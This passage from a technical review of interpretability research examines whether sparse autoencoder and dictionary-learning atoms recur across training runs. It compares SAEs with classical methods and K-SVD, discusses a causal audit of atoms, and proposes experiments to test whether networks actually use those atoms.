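If an atom represents something real in the network, we hope to find it again after training from a different random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Meta's language model Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the roughly 131,000 atoms in an SAE were shared across seeds. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

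Paulo and Belrose also found TopK SAEs less stable than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity. Song and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in their settings. The results may differ because the studies had different numbers of inactive atoms, which stay close to their random starting directions during training.

The length of training also matters. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) counts an atom as matched if its absolute cosine similarity with some atom from the other run exceeds 0.9. For SAEs with 16,384 atoms, the share of matched atoms rose with training to 19.8% after about 200 million activations. It was almost zero for SAEs trained repeatedly on just 12,288 activations. Two runs that started from the same weights but used the data in a different order matched on only 30% of their atoms, so the starting weights aren't the only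 cause of disagreement.

Runs can share structure even when their individual atoms agree poorly. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) argues, as its title indicates, that individual atoms vary between runs while the subspaces they span recur. This resembles the earlier example of two atoms rotated within a plane, where the data determine the plane more firmly than the directions inside it.

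### Are classical methods more stable?

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with two classical methods on DINOv2 activations. Semi-NMF writes activations as non-negative combinations of unrestricted atoms, and Convex-NMF also requires each atom to be a weighted average of data points. Stability in the table is the average cosine similarity between atoms from different runs after the best one-to-one matching. Every dictionary had 2,000 atoms.

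| Method | Variance explained | Stability | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE with L1 | 83.9% | 0.71 | 0.838 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.54 | 0.728 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 89.9% | 0.54 | 0.560 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.93 | 0.999 |
| Convex-NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 | 0.999 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 | 0.973 |

The classical methods are much more stable, but they leave far more variance unexplained. Capturing only the strongest patterns may make it easier to find the same ones each time.

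Their atoms also share a direction, which raises the cosine similarity between any two of them. Fel and colleagues report a stable rank of 5.4 for Semi-NMF and 142 for the TopK SAE. For unit-length atoms and the usual definition of stable rank, its inverse is the average squared cosine similarity between the atoms and the direction they share most, which is 0.19 for Semi-NMF and 0.007 for the SAE. The shared direction is too weak to explain a stability of 0.93 by itself, but it gives Semi-NMF an advantage unrelated to finding the same concepts.

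The archetypal SAE seems to combine the stability of the classical methods with the accuracy of an SAE, but the similarity of its dictionaries after training doesn't show that separate runs converge. It builds each atom as a weighted average of k-means cluster centres, and the relaxed version allows small deviations from that average. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out in *Ablating Archetypes* that every run starts from the same cluster centres, so the dictionaries are identical before training.

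Two experiments separated the effect of the archetypal constraint from the effect of starting every run from the same cluster centres. In the first, archetypal SAEs were trained on Pythia-160M from random starting dictionaries. After 50 million tokens, the average cosine distance from an atom to its nearest match in the other run was about 0.35, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs. In the second, ordinary TopK SAEs started from the shared cluster centres. On a small DINOv2 data set, this reduced the matched distance between runs from 0.433 to 0.068, well below the archetypal SAE's 0.243. In these experiments, the shared start explains the stability, and the archetypal constraint makes agreement worse.

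Brzozowski and Chung also show how much a nonzero mean activation can distort cosine similarity. Subtracting the mean reduced the average pairwise similarity between their cluster centres for Pythia-160M from 0.362 to 0.002.

Fel and colleagues didn't include K-SVD or online dictionary learning in their comparison, and Semi-NMF is too different from either method for its results to be evidence about them. The closest evidence for K-SVD comes from Arora and colleagues, who found that dictionaries learned from different random starts overlapped heavily, but they used word embeddings rather than activations.

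K-SVD has no encoder, which is one reason to expect it to be more stable than an SAE. In earlier work on aligned training, Brzozowski and Chung argue that SAEs are unstable partly because their encoder and decoder directions can vary independently. An atom can reconstruct an activation exactly on its own only if the inner product of its encoder and decoder vectors is one. Enforcing this for every atom made SAEs more similar across seeds. Without an encoder, K-SVD and online dictionary learning can't have this source of instability, though they can still reach different local minima.

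### Do K-SVD and SAEs find the same atoms?

Two different dictionaries can score equally well on a benchmark, so similar scores are not enough to answer this question. Valentin and colleagues don't report how much DB-KSVD atoms overlap with SAE atoms, or how much they overlap across DB-KSVD runs with different seeds.

Measuring the overlap would take little compute with existing dictionaries. For each DB-KSVD atom, we could find the SAE atom with the highest absolute cosine similarity, then do the same in the other direction. Without the second search, a group of near-duplicate DB-KSVD atoms that all match one SAE atom could make the overlap look larger than it is.

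The overlap between an SAE and DB-KSVD would need to be compared with the overlap between SAE runs and the overlap between DB-KSVD runs. If two SAEs trained with different seeds share only 30% of their atoms, a 25% overlap between an SAE and DB-KSVD would mean that changing the method changes the atoms little more than changing the seed does. Both methods should also be trained on the same amount of data, since agreement between SAEs grows with training and DB-KSVD used far less data.

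### Can a coding step be too strong?

The network may not use an atom even if every method finds it. Bricken and colleagues therefore warned that iterative methods might be "too strong". A neuron in a later layer computes an inner product with its input and then applies a simple nonlinearity. An SAE's encoder does much the same, so such a neuron could also detect any feature the encoder can. If recovering a feature takes 100 steps of FISTA, the network may be unable to detect it.

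Activations can contain such features because they preserve information about the input even if the network does not use it. Hillar and Sommer describe the experiment with compressed image patches, in which dictionary learning recovered edge-like patterns although the random matrix had not learned to represent edges and nothing in the system used them.

One reply is that a network has many layers, so it can read features that a single layer would miss. In the earlier example with three features 120° apart, the code (1, 0.4, 0) gives inner products of 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7, so a ReLU encoder misses the second feature. A second layer could take the inner product for that feature and add half of the first layer's outputs for the other two. This gives −0.1 + 0.4 = 0.3, so the layer detects the feature. For the code (1, 0, 0), the result is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, which is correct because the second feature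 is absent. A transformer could do this because its residual stream carries the original activation forward along with the first layer's outputs.

This reply shows that failing to find a feature in one pass doesn't prove that the network can't use it. Whether any network has learned the extra step remains open, so the objection has to be checked separately for each feature.

In O'Neill and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2, the encoder with a hidden layer produced more interpretable atoms than the ordinary SAE, which suggests a second reply. But an atom could also score highly on interpretability if it matched an easily described pattern in the text that the network doesn't use.

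A comparison of coding steps also isn't enough for the objection to favour SAEs, because a one-pass encoder shows at most that the network could read a feature, not that it does.

### Bal's causal audit

Bal tested whether atoms that point in the right direction also behave correctly. The audit used the small model described earlier, which represents 22 features well in eight dimensions, and two TopK SAEs: one with k = 4 that had recovered every feature, and a deliberately poor one with k = 13.

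For each feature, Bal found the atom with the highest absolute cosine similarity and made two interventions:

- Ablation activates only that feature and sets the atom's coefficient to zero. If the atom carries the feature, the model's output for it should fall while the other outputs barely change.
- Steering leaves the feature inactive and forces the atom's coefficient to a fixed value. The output for the feature should then rise.

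Bal calls an atom causally inert if it is never active when its matched feature is present. Setting its coefficient to zero then can't have any effect. Bal later repeated the experiment with a fully reproducible training procedure:

| SAE | Features with a match of at least 0.90 | Inert atoms |
|---|---|---|
| First run, k = 4 | 22 of 22 | 2 of 22 matches (9%) |
| First run, k = 13 | about 2 of 22 | 17 of 22 matches (77%) |
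| Repeat, k = 4 | 22 of 22 | 2 of 22 good matches (9%) |
| Repeat, k = 13 | 18 of 22 | 3 of 18 good matches (17%) |

Bal's abstract describes the 77% figure as a share of the features that passed the 0.90 threshold, but it is a share of all 22 matches in the poor SAE, most of which fell below that threshold. Bal names only one inert atom above the threshold, with a similarity of 0.92. A repeat with the same settings produced a much better dictionary, in which 17% of the good matches were inert.

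The inert atoms in the well-trained SAE are more surprising, because their cosine similarities were above 0.999. Here the model had stored two features in opposite directions, and the SAE had learned one atom for both. The atom matches both features by absolute cosine similarity, but the ReLU makes it active for only one. Forcing its coefficient to a negative value raised the output for the other feature, with little effect on the rest. The direction therefore affects the model, even though the second feature never appears in the SAE's codes.

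K-SVD would avoid this problem because it can use the same atom with a negative coefficient. K-SVD with matching pursuit would also pass Bal's activity test automatically. When only one feature is active, the activation points along that feature's direction, so matching pursuit first picks the atom with the highest absolute cosine similarity to it. Bal's matching rule selects the same atom, which would therefore be active every time, however poor the match. A useful audit of K-SVD would need activations with several features and would have to rely on the effects of interventions.

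Bal also audited an SAE for GPT-2 Small, using sets of example sentences for 83 concepts. Only seven concepts matched an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, and one of those seven atoms was inert. With only seven atoms, the true share of inert ones could be anywhere from under 1% to over 50%. Ablating a matched atom typically affected its own concept only 1.6 times as much as the other concepts, compared with more than 100 times for the well-trained SAE in the small model.

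### Which experiment would settle the question for K-SVD?

DB-KSVD's results on RAVEL show that changing its coefficients can alter Gemma-2-2B's predictions. But RAVEL covers only a few labelled concepts, and it doesn't separately test the atoms that the "too strong" objection is about.

To find those atoms, we could train a one-pass predictor (a linear map and a ReLU) for each K-SVD atom and test how well it reproduces the coefficients from matching pursuit. If it does well, the atom isn't too strong in Bricken and colleagues' sense. The interesting atoms are those whose coefficients follow a clear pattern in the text but are poorly predicted.

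For each of these atoms, we could take pairs of inputs that differ in the concept the atom seems to represent. We would replace the atom's coefficient in one input with its value from the other and add only the resulting change to the original activation. This leaves the other coefficients and the reconstruction error unchanged. We would then run the remaining layers and check whether the predictions change as the concept implies, while predictions about other concepts stay the same.

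Changing the activation along one atom also changes the readings of every feature that overlaps with it, so an effect might come from those features instead. A control could apply a change of the same size along only the part of the atom that lies in the span of nearby, easily readable atoms. If the full change has the predicted effect and the control doesn't, the network uses something specific to the K-SVD atom. If both have the same effect, the readable atoms are enough to explain it. If neither has an effect across many kinds of text, the atom probably describes information in the activation that the network doesn't use.
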